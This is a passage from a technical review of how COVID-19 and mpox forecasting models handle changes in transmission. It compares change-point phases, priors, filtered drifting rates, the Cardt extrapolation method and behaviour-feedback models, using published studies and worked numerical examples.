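where Y(t) is the number of infections on day t that testing later detected, and (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Each cₖ changes the slope at a change point τₖ. The model has no susceptible or infected groups, and the dates come from the data without priors centred on policies.

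Küchenhoff and colleagues estimate that infections grew by 32% a day until 5 March and by about 10% a day until 10 March, then fell by 2% a day until 27 March and by 6% a day after that. They put the main turning point between 9 and 13 March, at least ten days before the contact ban. They connect it with the first bans on mass events, an appeal by Chancellor Merkel on 11 March, and news coverage of the outbreak in Bergamo, but they don't think the data can separate the effects of individual measures.

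Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues (2020) had already replied to similar objections in *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks*. They argued that new infections can fall for a time even though R stays above 1. New infections per day equal βSI/N, so a sudden cut in β reduces them at once, while the number of infected people, I, changes only gradually. If R is still above 1, new infections then grow again from the lower level.

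The median estimates in the table above produce this pattern. With three-day ramps, new infections peak around 15 March and fall by a quarter in three days. They then rise slowly by about 10% until 23 March, when the third change cuts them by another 40%. In the original model, therefore, infections also peak before the contact ban, only a few days later than Küchenhoff and colleagues found. The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened next without the ban.

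In their reply, Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues also tested the method of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which estimated R by dividing the cases in one four-day period by the cases in the previous four days. They simulated an epidemic with the transmission rates they had inferred for Germany. After the second change in transmission, the institute's method estimated R to be below 1 when the simulated value was still above 1. Their own method recovered the right values, but they point out that the simulated data came from the same SIR model that they fitted. The simulation shows that the institute's method could produce this error, but does not show that it did so in Germany.

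Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues also refitted their model to symptom dates and reported that their main conclusions held. Küchenhoff and colleagues, however, say the refit clearly shows R falling earlier than in the first analysis, and they call the temporary dip a peculiarity of the SIR model. That description is too narrow, because any model in which new infections equal R times current infectiousness produces a dip when R falls suddenly. But the dip depends on an abrupt change, and Küchenhoff and colleagues are right that behaviour rarely changes so abruptly.

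Both analyses place most of the slowdown before the contact ban. In the SIR model, the growth rate had already fallen from 0.30 to 0.02 per day by then. They disagree about whether infections between mid-March and the ban were growing or shrinking by 2% a day. Over four weeks, the two rates would give case numbers that differ by a factor of three.

Changes in testing could account for part of the gap. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of infections detected in the main age groups fell steadily by half between 2 March and 12 April. That would lower the apparent growth rate by about 1.5 percentage points in mid-March, so falling detection could explain most of the 2% daily decline, but not the much larger slowdown before it.

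Neither model separates age groups in its national fit, although the turning point differed by age. Küchenhoff and colleagues analysed people aged 80 and over separately and found a turning point in infections on 25 March, about two weeks later than in the national total.

### How many phases to allow

Adding phases nearly always improves the fit to past data, so modellers need a rule for when to stop. Dehning and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each day's count from all the other days, with lower scores indicating better predictions.

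| Change points | Score | Growth per day in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 927 ± 9 | +0.03 |
| 1 | 819 ± 16 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 796 ± 17 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 787 ± 17 | −0.03 |

The single-phase model scores clearly worse than the models with two or three change points. It fitted one growth rate to the whole wave and still had cases rising by 3% a day in late April, when they were falling by about 3% a day. Extended for four weeks, those two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than five. The models with two and three change points score about equally well, because the model with two can lengthen its second ramp to cover part of the third change.

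All three multi-phase versions end with the same growth rate, so the number of earlier changes in the model hardly affected a forecast from 21 April. That number matters much more for estimating the effect of each measure. Leave-one-out scores are also an imperfect guide to forecasting, because the model can use the days on either side of the missing day, which makes the task easier than predicting next week. Dehning and colleagues would have preferred to test on new data but had too little of it so early in the epidemic.

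In *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics*, Lin, Neumann and colleagues (2021) made the same decision repeatedly while forecasting cases in the 15 largest US metropolitan areas. At first they also fitted a curve that could rise and fall only once. In Atlanta, it predicted that cases would peak in late April or early May 2020 and then decline, although reported cases showed no clear downward trend. They dropped the curve in June, after every area had gone through more than one wave.

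Their main model divides people into those who mix freely and those who practise social distancing. Distancing cuts a person's chance of infection by 90%. The basic transmission rate stays constant, and each new phase changes the share of people who distance and the speed at which the population moves towards that share. A new phase therefore adds three parameters: a start date, a share and a speed.

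Lin and colleagues started with a model that had a single distancing phase and looked for signs that it no longer fit. They treated two days in a row with cases above the model's 97.5th percentile as a warning that transmission had risen. If the model is right, one such day should occur only one day in 40, and two in a row should be rarer than one in a thousand. For Phoenix, a model with a second phase later gave an estimated change date of 24 May 2020. Eight of the nine warnings there came after that date, the first of these on 2 June, nine days later.

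Lin and colleagues used two scores, AIC and BIC, to decide whether to add a second phase. Both reward a closer fit and penalise extra parameters, and BIC penalises them more heavily unless the dataset is very small. They added the phase only if it improved both scores by more than 10. By late June, five of the 15 areas met this test: Houston, Miami, Phoenix, San Francisco and Seattle. New York, Chicago, Dallas and Philadelphia would also have met it if the test had used AIC alone. For New York, the second phase improved AIC by 17 but BIC by only 8.6, so the number of phases depended on the choice of score as well as the data.

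Even when the evidence for a new phase was strong, estimates of its parameters still changed as more data arrived. With data up to 18 June, Lin and colleagues estimated that the share of people distancing in Phoenix had dropped from 49% to 38%. With eight more days of data, the estimates were 55% and 34%, which nearly doubled the estimated drop.

Lin and colleagues checked forecasts one, four and seven days ahead for July to September 2020 and found only a weak tendency to predict too few cases. They did not compare these forecasts with a single-phase version or a naive baseline, so the check does not show how much the extra phases helped.

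In *Multiphasic Stochastic Epidemic Models*, Barmpounakis and Demiris (2023) model the average number of infections per case before allowing for immunity, which corresponds to β/γ, as a series of constant levels, one for each phase. They compare fixing the number of phases with letting the model estimate it. In the fixed version, the modeller fits the data several times with different numbers of phases and keeps the one with the best cross-validation score. The model estimates the dates of the changes between phases from the data, without any information about policies.

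Their other two versions are nonparametric, which here means the modeller doesn't set the number of phases in advance. One assumes that new phases arrive at random at a constant average rate, so a longer epidemic tends to have more of them. The other uses a Dirichlet process, which assigns each day to one of many possible transmission levels but favours using only a few.

To test the fixed version, Barmpounakis and Demiris simulated 250 days of an epidemic with five phases and fitted the model to the daily deaths. The model with five change points scored best, although the simulation had only four. The extra change point wrongly made the first ten days, when deaths were scarce, a separate phase. After those days, the model recovered the dates of the changes and the levels of transmission well.

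When the model had too few phases, it still recovered the early ones but averaged the last ones together. Slightly too many phases did little harm, and the model still recovered the true pattern. Using too few is the more serious mistake for forecasting, because forecasters extend the last phase. The nonparametric versions recovered the number, dates and levels of the phases from daily infections. Their estimates of the first and last phases were noisy when they used deaths, which forecasters are more likely to have.

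Huang and colleagues limit the number of phases by giving each time step a small prior probability of starting a new one. The modeller can make a second change immediately after the first even less likely. The model adds extra phases only where the data support them strongly enough to outweigh this prior.

Piecewise trend models usually search over possible dates for the changes in trend. Küchenhoff and colleagues tried one to six change points, stopping at six because the series had only 61 days. Using BIC, they chose four for Germany and five for Bavaria. They caution that the true confidence intervals for the dates are wider than the ones they report, which leave out the uncertainty from choosing the number of change points and estimating the infection dates.

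Saraiva and Pereira (2021), in *Piecewise Modeling the Accumulated Daily Growth of COVID-19 Deaths*, used a simpler search for the Brazilian state of São Paulo. They split the series of cumulative deaths at each possible date, fitted three types of growth curve to each part, and kept the date with the smallest error. With 90 days of data, the best date was day 20. A search like this can date a change accurately, but here the estimate came ten weeks after the change.

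Online detection aims to shorten that wait by updating the estimates as data arrive. In *PREPARE*, Shahtori and Atashzar (2024) fitted a model to 31 days of German data, forecast the next seven days, and then moved the window forward a week. The model also used the dates of lockdowns, new variants and the start of vaccination. Its forecasts followed the trend in infections until early December 2020, then jumped well away from it and recovered once the window contained enough newer data. The short window limited how long old data could distort the forecasts, but it did not prevent the initial error.

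Over a long epidemic, the phases can become very short. *On the parametrization of epidemiologic models* (2021) closely fits German infections, intensive care occupancy and deaths from March 2020 to March 2021, but only with 28 change dates, nine fixed and 19 estimated from the data. The model therefore has a change every two weeks on average, which is about as long as Dehning and colleagues found a change takes to show fully in reported cases. A forecaster using such a model in real time would often extend a phase that had already ended.

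### What a prior range does

Priors on the transmission rate have different effects in past and future phases. If a phase has data, the prior steadies the estimate while the data are few and loses influence as they accumulate. When both sources of information have roughly normal errors, the combined estimate of the growth rate is

r = (r₀/s₀² + r₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²),

where r₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and r₁ and s₁ are the estimate from the data and its standard error.

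Suppose again that reported cases fall at 0.05 per day after a lockdown, with daily counts that scatter by 10% around the trend. Suppose also that earlier lockdowns suggest a growth rate of −0.02 per day, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table shows 14-day forecasts that start from 1,000 cases a day, for which the correct forecast is 497. For simplicity, the estimate from the data is exactly right each time, and the 95% ranges include only the uncertainty in the growth rate.

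| Days of data in the new phase | Weight on the data | Forecast with the prior | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 756 (332–1,721) | none possible |
| 4 | 31% | 663 (335–1,314) | 497 (146–1,694) |
| 7 | 72% | 560 (361–868) | 497 (296–834) |
| 14 | 95% | 506 (424–605) | 497 (414–596) |

After four days, the prior raises the forecast, moving it away from the right answer, but also makes the range much narrower. In practice, the estimate from four days of data would usually be fairly inaccurate, and the prior would prevent the worst errors. After two weeks, the prior makes hardly any difference.

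The prior helps here because it is wide enough to include the true value. If the forecaster had been more confident and used a standard deviation of 0.01, the range on day 0 would have been 574 to 994, which excludes the outcome, and the range after a week of data would still have excluded it.

Some quantities remain uncertain however long a phase lasts, and their estimates continue to depend on the prior. In the German study, the prior for γ had a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.19, and the posterior range was 0.09 to 0.18. The data barely narrowed the range because early growth depends on β − γ, not on either rate alone. The estimated fall in β from 0.43 to 0.09 therefore depends partly on an assumed infectious period of about eight days, whereas the estimated growth rates depend mainly on the data.

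Lin and colleagues used much looser priors for the parameters they estimated. For example, their prior for the share of people distancing was uniform between 0 and 1. But they fixed 14 other parameters, which amounts to giving each one a prior with no width. One of these was the protection from distancing, which they arbitrarily set at tenfold because the data could not separate it from the share of people who distance. Their estimate that distancing in Phoenix fell to 38% therefore depends on that choice.

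### Which phase governs the forecast

Most multi-phase models forecast by extending the latest phase. Their forecasts therefore behave like those of a single-phase model fitted to recent data, and can likewise go wrong if transmission changes again.

The São Paulo forecasts show how quickly a phase can go out of date. After 30 days, Saraiva and Pereira fitted a single growth curve that levelled off at 1,099 deaths, and the actual total passed that number during the following month. After 90 days, their two-phase model fitted much better and levelled off at 23,569. The curve they chose for the second phase always levels off, so they were assuming that no further wave would follow. At the 150-day update they identified a third phase, and by late April 2021 the state had recorded 96,191 deaths.

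Saraiva and Pereira report that the two-phase model was only 1.5% off for total deaths on day 81, the day it gave for the peak. But they had fitted the model to data up to day 89, so this error measures how well it fits, not how well it forecasts.

A forecast can include a phase that has no data yet if the forecaster knows that a measure has just started or is about to start. Dehning and colleagues did this using priors set with the information available on 28 March 2020, when only the first of the three changes could be detected in case reports. In the first version of their paper, on 1 April, they reported evidence for two changes and predicted the third. They suggest using the measured effects of past interventions as priors for similar future ones.

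In a phase without data, the prior largely determines the forecast. The prior for β after the contact ban had a median of 0.0625 and a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.17. After two weeks, case numbers at the two ends of this range differ by a factor of about seven. Cases fall quickly at the low end and are still growing at the high end. Dehning and colleagues therefore presented diverging scenarios and wrote that reliable forecasts were very difficult at that stage.

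A forecaster may also want to allow for a change that nobody has announced or noticed. Suppose reported cases are at 1,000 a day and, after two weeks of data, are clearly falling at a rate of 0.05 per day. Extending this phase for 28 days gives 247 cases a day, with a 95% range of about 170 to 350 from the uncertainty in the growth rate. Now suppose that at the start of each week there is a 10% chance that a new phase begins to show in the reports, with cases growing at 0.05 per day. To keep the example simple, only one such change can happen.

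| New phase first shows in reports | Probability | Cases on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Not within 28 days | 65.6% | 247 |
| Day 21 | 7.3% | 497 |
| Day 14 | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| Day 7 | 9.0% | 2,014 |
| Day 0 | 10.0% | 4,055 |

The median is still 247, but the mean rises to 866, and there is a 27% chance that cases will be no lower than they are today. If these probabilities are right, the original range of 170 to 350 has about a 62% chance of containing the actual number of cases, not 95%. The range was narrow because it was calculated on the assumption that the current phase would last.

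With a reporting delay of ten days, a new phase that appears in the data on day 0 or day 7 began before the forecast is made. In this example, there is a 19% chance that transmission has already changed without any sign of it yet in the data.

The two-week record of decline provides no direct evidence about the weekly chance of a change or the growth rate that would follow, so both have to come from the prior. Halving the weekly chance to 5% lowers the mean forecast from 866 to 566 but leaves 4,055 inside a 95% range. Lowering the new growth rate from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the worst outcome from 4,055 to 1,751. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a change from how often past phases ended. The German model had 28 change dates in 13 months, which suggests that 10% a week may be too low.

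## Following gradual change without phases

Phases suit abrupt changes whose dates are roughly known. Other changes are gradual and have no clear date, such as a variant taking over during a month or caution wearing off over a summer. A stepwise model can follow these only by adding many phases, as the German model with 28 change dates did. Forecasters can avoid this by letting β change a little every day, or by leaving β out and extrapolating recent counts with a method that adapts quickly.

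### A transmission rate that drifts

In the simplest drifting model, the logarithm of β follows a random walk:

log βₜ = log βₜ₋₁ + ν εₜ,

where εₜ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and ν is the step size. With ν = 0.07, β typically changes by about 7% from one day to the next. The modeller gives no dates and does not say whether transmission will rise or fall.

Nobody observes β directly, so a filter infers it from case counts, one day at a time. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) uses an ensemble Kalman filter. The filter runs 200 copies of an epidemic model side by side, each with its own β and its own numbers of susceptible and infected people. The model is an SIR model with an extra group for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

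Each day, the filter first moves every copy forward. β takes a random step, and the equations give a predicted number of cases. The filter then compares the predictions with the reported count and shifts each copy's β by the surprise (reported minus predicted cases) times a factor called the gain:

K = Cov(log β, predicted cases) / (Var(predicted cases) + V),

where V is the variance that reporting noise would produce.

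Suppose the copies predict 100 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and copies with a higher β tend to predict more cases, so that log β and predicted cases have a covariance of 0.9. With the noise that Temfack and Wyse estimated for US mpox data, V is 302, so K is 0.9/(100 + 302), or 0.0022. If 130 cases are reported, log β rises by 0.067 on average, which raises β by about 7%. The estimate of expected cases rises only from 100 to 107, because about three quarters of the variance comes from reporting noise.

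The covariance lets a case count change the estimate of β. It takes time to build up, because people infected today will not become cases for several days. The copies that predict more cases today are those in which β has been high for some time, so the estimate lags behind a sudden change in β.

*A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) describes a particle filter, which differs from the Kalman filter in the last step. It weights each copy by how probable the reported count would be if that copy were right, whereas the Kalman filter shifts the copies. It then draws a new set at random according to the weights, so copies that fit the count well tend to be duplicated and the others tend to be dropped. Temfack and Wyse ran both filters on the mpox data and got similar estimates, but the particle filter took nearly two and a half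 hours and the Kalman filter took 16 minutes.

Both filters also recovered β well in three simulated epidemics, but β changed smoothly in all three, so the simulations do not show how well the filters track a sudden change.

### Speed against noise

The step size determines how strongly an unexpected count changes the filter's estimate of transmission. The table shows the results of applying a simple Kalman filter to the earlier lockdown example, in which the growth of reported cases drops from 10% to −5% a day and daily counts scatter by 10%. For simplicity, the growth rate takes the random steps rather than β. When β is 0.20, a 5% change in β changes growth by 0.01 per day.

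| Assumed daily step in growth | First day of decline with a negative estimate | Estimated growth after 7 days of decline | Standard error when growth is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Day 11 | +3.4% | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 | Day 6 | −2.5% | 1.1 points |
| 0.03 | Day 3 | −5.6% | 2.4 points |

With the largest step, the estimate catches up within a week, but random error in the growth rate can halve or nearly double a 14-day forecast even when nothing has changed. With the smallest step, this error moves the forecast by at most about 12%, but the filter still estimates that cases are growing a week after they began to fall.

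Modellers can estimate the step size from the data, but the estimate depends on the period. Steyn and colleagues let the logarithm of R follow a random walk and estimated a daily step of 0.24 for New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave in 2020. For April to July 2024 they got about 0.07, close to the 0.072 that Temfack and Wyse estimated for β in the mpox outbreak. If the step size comes from a calm period, the sudden drop in transmission that a lockdown can cause is almost impossible under the model. For example, if β falls from 0.20 to 0.05 overnight and ν is 0.072, the logarithm of β moves by 19 standard deviations, and the filter will spread the drop over many days.

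A drifting transmission rate also reflects whatever the rest of the model leaves out. In their simplest model of New Zealand's first wave, Steyn and colleagues estimated that R peaked at 6.8 on 17 March 2020. Many of the early cases were infected abroad, but this model counted them as local infections. When they separated imported cases and allowed for reporting noise, the estimated peak fell to 1.7 and moved to 23 March.

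### β beyond the last observation

The filter has no data to update its estimates after the forecast origin, so the forecaster has to choose how to model β from then on. One option is to let the random walk continue. Its median stays at the latest estimate, but its range widens every day. With ν = 0.072, the 95% range after two weeks runs from 41% below the latest estimate to 70% above it.

Steyn and colleagues continued the random walk in three versions of a four-week projection for New Zealand in July 2024. Every outcome fell inside the 95% intervals, and they concluded that the intervals were too wide. They suggest that R may tend to return towards a middle value, which a random walk does not account for. The evidence is weak, however, because all three projections covered the same four weeks.

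The other option is to hold β at its last estimate, as Temfack and Wyse did for mpox. They did the same for Irish COVID-19 cases in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026), reasoning that future changes in the risk of infection cannot be inferred from the data. The forecast intervals then account for randomness in infection and reporting and for uncertainty about the current β, but not for the chance that β will change.

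The Irish study gives each of four age groups its own β and uses a second-order random walk,

log βₜ = 2 log βₜ₋₁ − log βₜ₋₂ + εₜ,

where the variance of εₜ is estimated separately for each group. Here the daily change in log β persists, so the estimates are smoother. A 14-day forecast from 17 July 2022 was somewhat too high, and the 95% intervals covered between 79% and 93% of outcomes, depending on the age group. Temfack and Wyse attribute this partly to holding β fixed while it was still falling from its June peak. Continuing the second-order walk would have extended the fall, but it would also have extended any trend that was about to end. With only 14 days per group, one more miss lowers coverage by seven percentage points.

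### Where a simple autoregression did better

Temfack and Wyse made 14-day forecasts of the 2022 US mpox outbreak from nine dates and compared them with those of an autoregressive model. The autoregressive model predicts each day's cases from a constant plus a weighted sum of previous days' counts, without dividing people into susceptible and infected groups.

| Forecast date | WIS, filter | WIS, autoregression | 95% coverage, filter | 95% coverage, autoregression |
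|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 269.5 | 251.6 | 43% | 57% |
| 18 August | 121.3 | 94.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 September | 74.5 | 60.3 | 86% | 93% |
| 15 September | 43.9 | 55.5 | 100% | 79% |
| 29 September | 22.6 | 25.2 | 100% | 86% |
| 13 October | 15.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 79% |
| 27 October | 11.2 | 11.7 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 November | 8.5 | 9.6 | 100% | 64% |
| 24 November | 6.5 | 7.7 | 93% | 57% |

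Both models missed the turning point in early August. The autoregression scored better on the first three dates and the filter on the other six. The autoregression still has the lower average WIS over all nine dates, 59.8 against 63.7, because errors were largest when cases were high. The ranking therefore depends on whether each date counts equally or in proportion to its cases.

Temfack and Wyse attribute the filter's weaker results near the peak to the fixed β and the inertia of the epidemic model. They estimated an average infectious period of 18 days, so people already infected keep producing new cases for weeks at the β fixed in the forecast. If the latest estimate of R is still above 1, the forecast keeps rising. The autoregression can follow short-term changes in the counts directly. Its constant term may also have helped, since such models often pull high counts back towards their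 past average, and counts do fall after a peak.

Later in the outbreak, transmission was more stable and a fixed β was a reasonable assumption. The test was retrospective, and Temfack and Wyse warn that real-time results might have been worse.

*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) averages a drifting epidemic model with a Hawkes model, in which each case temporarily raises the expected number of new ones. Each model's weight depends on how well it predicted the most recent observations, so the weights can shift only after one model has started to predict worse than the other.

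### Extrapolation that does not return to the old level

Many statistical models have a built-in average to which their forecasts return. Clements and Hendry's account of location shifts implies that these models make repeated errors once the true average has moved. Suppose a model fitted to past data has an average growth rate of 10% a day, and any departure from that rate shrinks by a fifth each day. Growth in cases then falls to −5% and stays there. The model predicts −2% for the next day and slightly positive growth the day after. Starting from 1,000 cases a day, it forecasts nearly 2,300 two weeks later, but cases actually fall to 497.

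Differencing removes the old average. The forecaster models the daily change in the growth rate instead of the growth rate itself, so the forecast starts from the latest rate, −5%, and gives 497. But a single day of bad data can turn the forecast in the wrong direction, so forecasters damp the trend by shrinking the growth they extrapolate.

Cardt, a method developed by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, combines differencing, damping and averaging. For COVID-19 they first split the logarithm of the cumulative count into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder. Cardt then makes three forecasts of the trend:

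- One extends the average growth rate after removing unusually large changes.
- Another predicts each value from earlier ones, and switches to differences if the series shows little tendency to return to an average.
- The last halves the trend and corrects for recent errors.

Cardt averages the three forecasts and treats the result as if it were new data. It then fits a richer autoregressive model to the extended series and uses the fitted values as the final forecast.

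In the first weeks of the pandemic, this was not flexible enough. Castle, Doornik and Hendry also applied Cardt to the daily changes in the trend and added the forecasts back up in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). On its own, this version trended too strongly, so they averaged it with the standard one, which they admit may seem ad hoc.

The researchers expected these forecasts to run too high once an epidemic slowed, because a method that can follow exponential growth keeps some of the upward trend after growth has ended. The forecasts were too high for China, whose first wave was already over. When a country's growth passed its inflection point, the researchers switched to a version that relied more heavily on the last eight days, so the method in effect had one phase for growth and another for the slowdown.

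Cardt produced the Italian forecast of March 2020 that missed and then recovered a day later. Castle and colleagues also published an average of forecasts from the last four starting points. In Italy this average lagged behind the newest forecast, as it should after a sudden shift. A wide gap between the two is therefore a sign that something has changed, though it does not show whether the change is in the epidemic or in the data.

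### How Cardt compared with epidemic models

Castle and colleagues compared Cardt's forecasts of the UK's cumulative totals with those of two American groups. Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the infection rate statistically and mapped it to reported data. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) combined disease transmission models with statistical ones. The table shows average absolute errors as a percentage of the total.

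| Target and rival | Forecasts per horizon | Rival, 1 day | Cardt, 1 day | Rival, 7 days | Cardt, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Los Alamos | 51 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Deaths, Los Alamos | 51 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths, IHME | 18 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% |

The comparison with Los Alamos runs from 30 April to 28 October 2020, and the one with IHME from 10 April to 2 August. Cardt clearly did better than IHME at both horizons. It did better than Los Alamos only on deaths, and barely so in forecasts a week ahead.

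These percentages look small partly because most of a cumulative total is already known. If 40,000 people have died and 700 more die in the following week, a forecast of no new deaths is wrong by only 1.7%. Both comparisons also average over all dates, without separating the days after a break, and neither includes a naive baseline. Some of the reduction in error came from adjusting to changes in the data, such as the removal of about 30,000 duplicate UK cases on 2 July.

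An earlier comparison of Cardt with Imperial College London's forecasts also scores the deaths in each week, which avoids the problem with cumulative totals. It covers 104 weekly forecasts for several countries. In the week ending 11 April 2020, Imperial's average error was 91% of the week's deaths and Cardt's was 31%. Two weeks later, when daily deaths were falling in most countries, Imperial's was 33% and Cardt's was 27%. As a share of total deaths, the errors for that later week were only 9% and 7%, respectively.

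Both groups were overconfident. Imperial's 95% intervals contained 65% of outcomes, and Cardt's 80% intervals contained 60%. In the later comparison with Los Alamos, Cardt's 80% intervals for cases a week ahead contained exactly 80% of outcomes.

Castle and colleagues propose using Cardt alongside epidemic models to forecast a few days ahead. They acknowledge that it cannot reproduce an epidemic's full rise and levelling-off over a long horizon.

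### The same break, three ways

The table compares the drifting model with a discrete-phase model and an extrapolation on the lockdown example, which has a ten-day reporting delay. It gives the average error of a 14-day forecast and, once the change is visible, the standard error of the estimated growth rate in brackets. The phase model has the right date for the break but no prior estimate of the lockdown's effect. The drifting model uses the middle step size from the earlier table. The extrapolation extends the latest week's growth without damping, so it is much cruder than Cardt.

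| Days since lockdown | Discrete phases | Drifting rate | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times too high | 1.8 times too high | 1.8 times too high |
| 7 | 5.2 times too high | 5.2 times too high | 5.2 times too high |
| 17 | None (1.9 points) | 1.6 times too high (1.1 points) | None (2.0 points) |
| 30 | None (0.4 points) | 3% too low (1.1 points) | None (2.0 points) |

On the day of the lockdown and a week later, the three methods make the same error, unless the phase model starts a new phase with a prior range for β. A standard random walk and extrapolation have no way to include such outside information. Damping happens to help on day 7, when halving the extrapolated growth cuts the error from a factor of 5.2 to 2.6, but once cases are falling steadily, the same halving makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.4.

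By day 17, reported cases have been falling for a week. The drifting model still uses data from before the break, which makes its estimate the least noisy but its forecast too high. The phase model's result is a best case because it assumes the modeller has already recognised the new phase. In Phoenix, even the first warning took nine days.

After a month, the phase model is the most precise because it uses all 20 days of data since reported cases turned, while the other methods keep discounting older data even when nothing has changed. If transmission changes again, though, the other methods start adapting without anyone deciding that a new phase has begun.

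The drifting model forecasts better than the phase model when change is gradual. Suppose a new variant raises the growth rate by 0.2 percentage points every day. The drifting model's estimate lags the true rate by four or five days. A phase model fitted to the last 20 days lags by about ten, because it estimates the growth rate at the middle of the phase. Two weeks into the forecast, cases are about 1.4 times the drifting model's forecast and 1.6 times the phase model's. The gap between the methods is modest because most of the drifting model's error comes from holding β fixed while the variant is still spreading, rather than from this lag. Extending the trend in β would remove that error, but the forecast would then be too high once the variant had replaced its predecessor.

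## Models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic

The methods described so far estimate a change in transmission from the data, or rely on a forecaster who knows that a measure is coming. But the epidemic itself can cause some of these changes. People cut their contacts as deaths rise and resume them as deaths fall, and governments tighten and relax their rules for the same reason. A model that includes this response could forecast a turn in the epidemic before it appears in the data.

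People often respond before anyone orders them to. In Berlin, most of the change in behaviour came before the contact ban, according to the mobility data in *A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19 based on a traffic simulation* (2020). In *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic*, Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2022) estimate that R fell below 1 on 30 April in the 1995 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the virus was not identified and control measures did not begin until 9 May. When they simulated the outbreak with transmission falling only from 9 May, it infected 116 people on average, against 316 in reality. A model in which transmission responded to cases came closer, with 235. In that model the response began after about 100 cases and never lapsed, so it amounts to a change point triggered by the epidemic.

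### How feedback produces plateaus and waves

A simple formula makes transmission fall as deaths rise:

β(t) = β₀ / (1 + kD),

where β₀ is the transmission rate without any response, D is recent daily deaths per million people, and k is the strength of the response. Suppose β₀/γ = 2.5 and k = 0.5, and ignore the depletion of susceptible people. R is then 2.5/(1 + 0.5D), which starts at 2.5 and reaches 1 at 3 deaths per million a day. Above that level infections shrink, and below it they grow. The feedback therefore pushes deaths towards 3 per million a day, which gives a plateau instead of a single peak.

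With depletion included, the plateau lies at

D = (β₀S/(γN) − 1) / k,

so it sinks as people become immune. This can take a long time. If 0.7% of infections are fatal, 3 deaths per million a day means that about 1.3% of the population catches the disease each month. With a constant β and the same R₀, the number of infectious people would keep growing until 60% of the population had caught it.

A smooth plateau requires a quick response, but deaths lag infections by weeks. With γ = 0.1 and a lag of three weeks, infections stop growing on the day deaths reach 3 per million a day, but the deaths from the previous three weeks of rising infections have yet to occur. Deaths climb to about 16 per million a day, fall to about 1.4, and peak again at about 5, roughly three months after the first peak. A forecaster who assumed that deaths would keep growing at the same rate as on the day they reached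 3 would predict 49 a day three weeks later, about three times the number in the model.

Such waves die out only if the lag is short enough. Near the plateau, deaths 1% above the plateau level lower the growth rate by 1% of γ(1 − γ/β₀), a coefficient equal to 0.06 per day in this example. Small waves shrink if this coefficient times the lag is less than π/2, so the lag must be shorter than 26 days here. The strength of the response, k, sets the height of the plateau but does not affect whether the waves shrink.

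Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted this formula and two similar ones to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. Each formula fitted better than a constant β in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant-β model gave a lower R₀ everywhere but more total infections, because only the depletion of susceptible people could end its wave. For their main analysis, Pant and colleagues kept only places with a clear peak and decline. This excluded places where deaths stayed high after the peak, although the formula predicts such a plateau when people respond quickly.

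### Long-range forecasts of US deaths

Researchers have fitted feedback models to data more often than they have tested the models' forecasts. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, in which 68% of studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with outcomes.

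Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, studied which model features were associated with accuracy, using 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, submitted to the US hub between April 2020 and March 2021. Some forecasts were for 20 weeks ahead. For the first four or five weeks, statistical models and combined forecasts were more accurate than SIR-type models that ran on from their original starting values, but they were less accurate at longer horizons. SIR-type models that reset their current number of infected people to match the latest data did best on average at both short and long range.

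Only one of the hub's models clearly included feedback, so the hub's records could not show whether feedback helped. That model, IHME's, switched restrictions on and off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million a day, and it was among the most accurate at long range.

Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a small test model, SEIRb, in which

β = β₀w / (1 + αf)ᶜ.

Here f is perceived risk, a delayed measure of deaths per person, w is the effect of the weather, and α and c set the strength and shape of the response. Perceived risk can rise faster than it fades. With c = 1 and no delay or weather effect, the formula reduces to the simple one above. The model was fitted to data up to the day before each of 46 Sundays from May 2020 to March 2021, and each fit was used to forecast deaths in 53 states and territories for the next 20 weeks.

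SEIRb beat the median of the available models' forecasts, and it ranked second among individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. When Rahmandad and colleagues removed the behavioural feedback, it did worse than that median and most of the individual models. Resetting the number of infected people improved forecasts for the first eight weeks, and the weather effect improved them mainly at longer horizons.

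These results are strong evidence against a constant β, but they do not show that models with feedback forecast better than multi-phase models. The version without feedback was a single-phase model except that its transmission rate varied with the weather, and the experiment had no version with change points. Rahmandad and colleagues tested SEIRb on the same year of the pandemic from which they had drawn its features, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Because the epidemics in different states rose and fell together, there were also far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

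Feedback may also explain why the naive baseline is hard to beat. If behaviour keeps bringing R back towards 1, deaths next month will tend to resemble deaths this week, which is what the baseline forecasts. The best models in the study beat the baseline at every horizon, but their advantage stopped growing after 12 weeks.

### Comparisons across places

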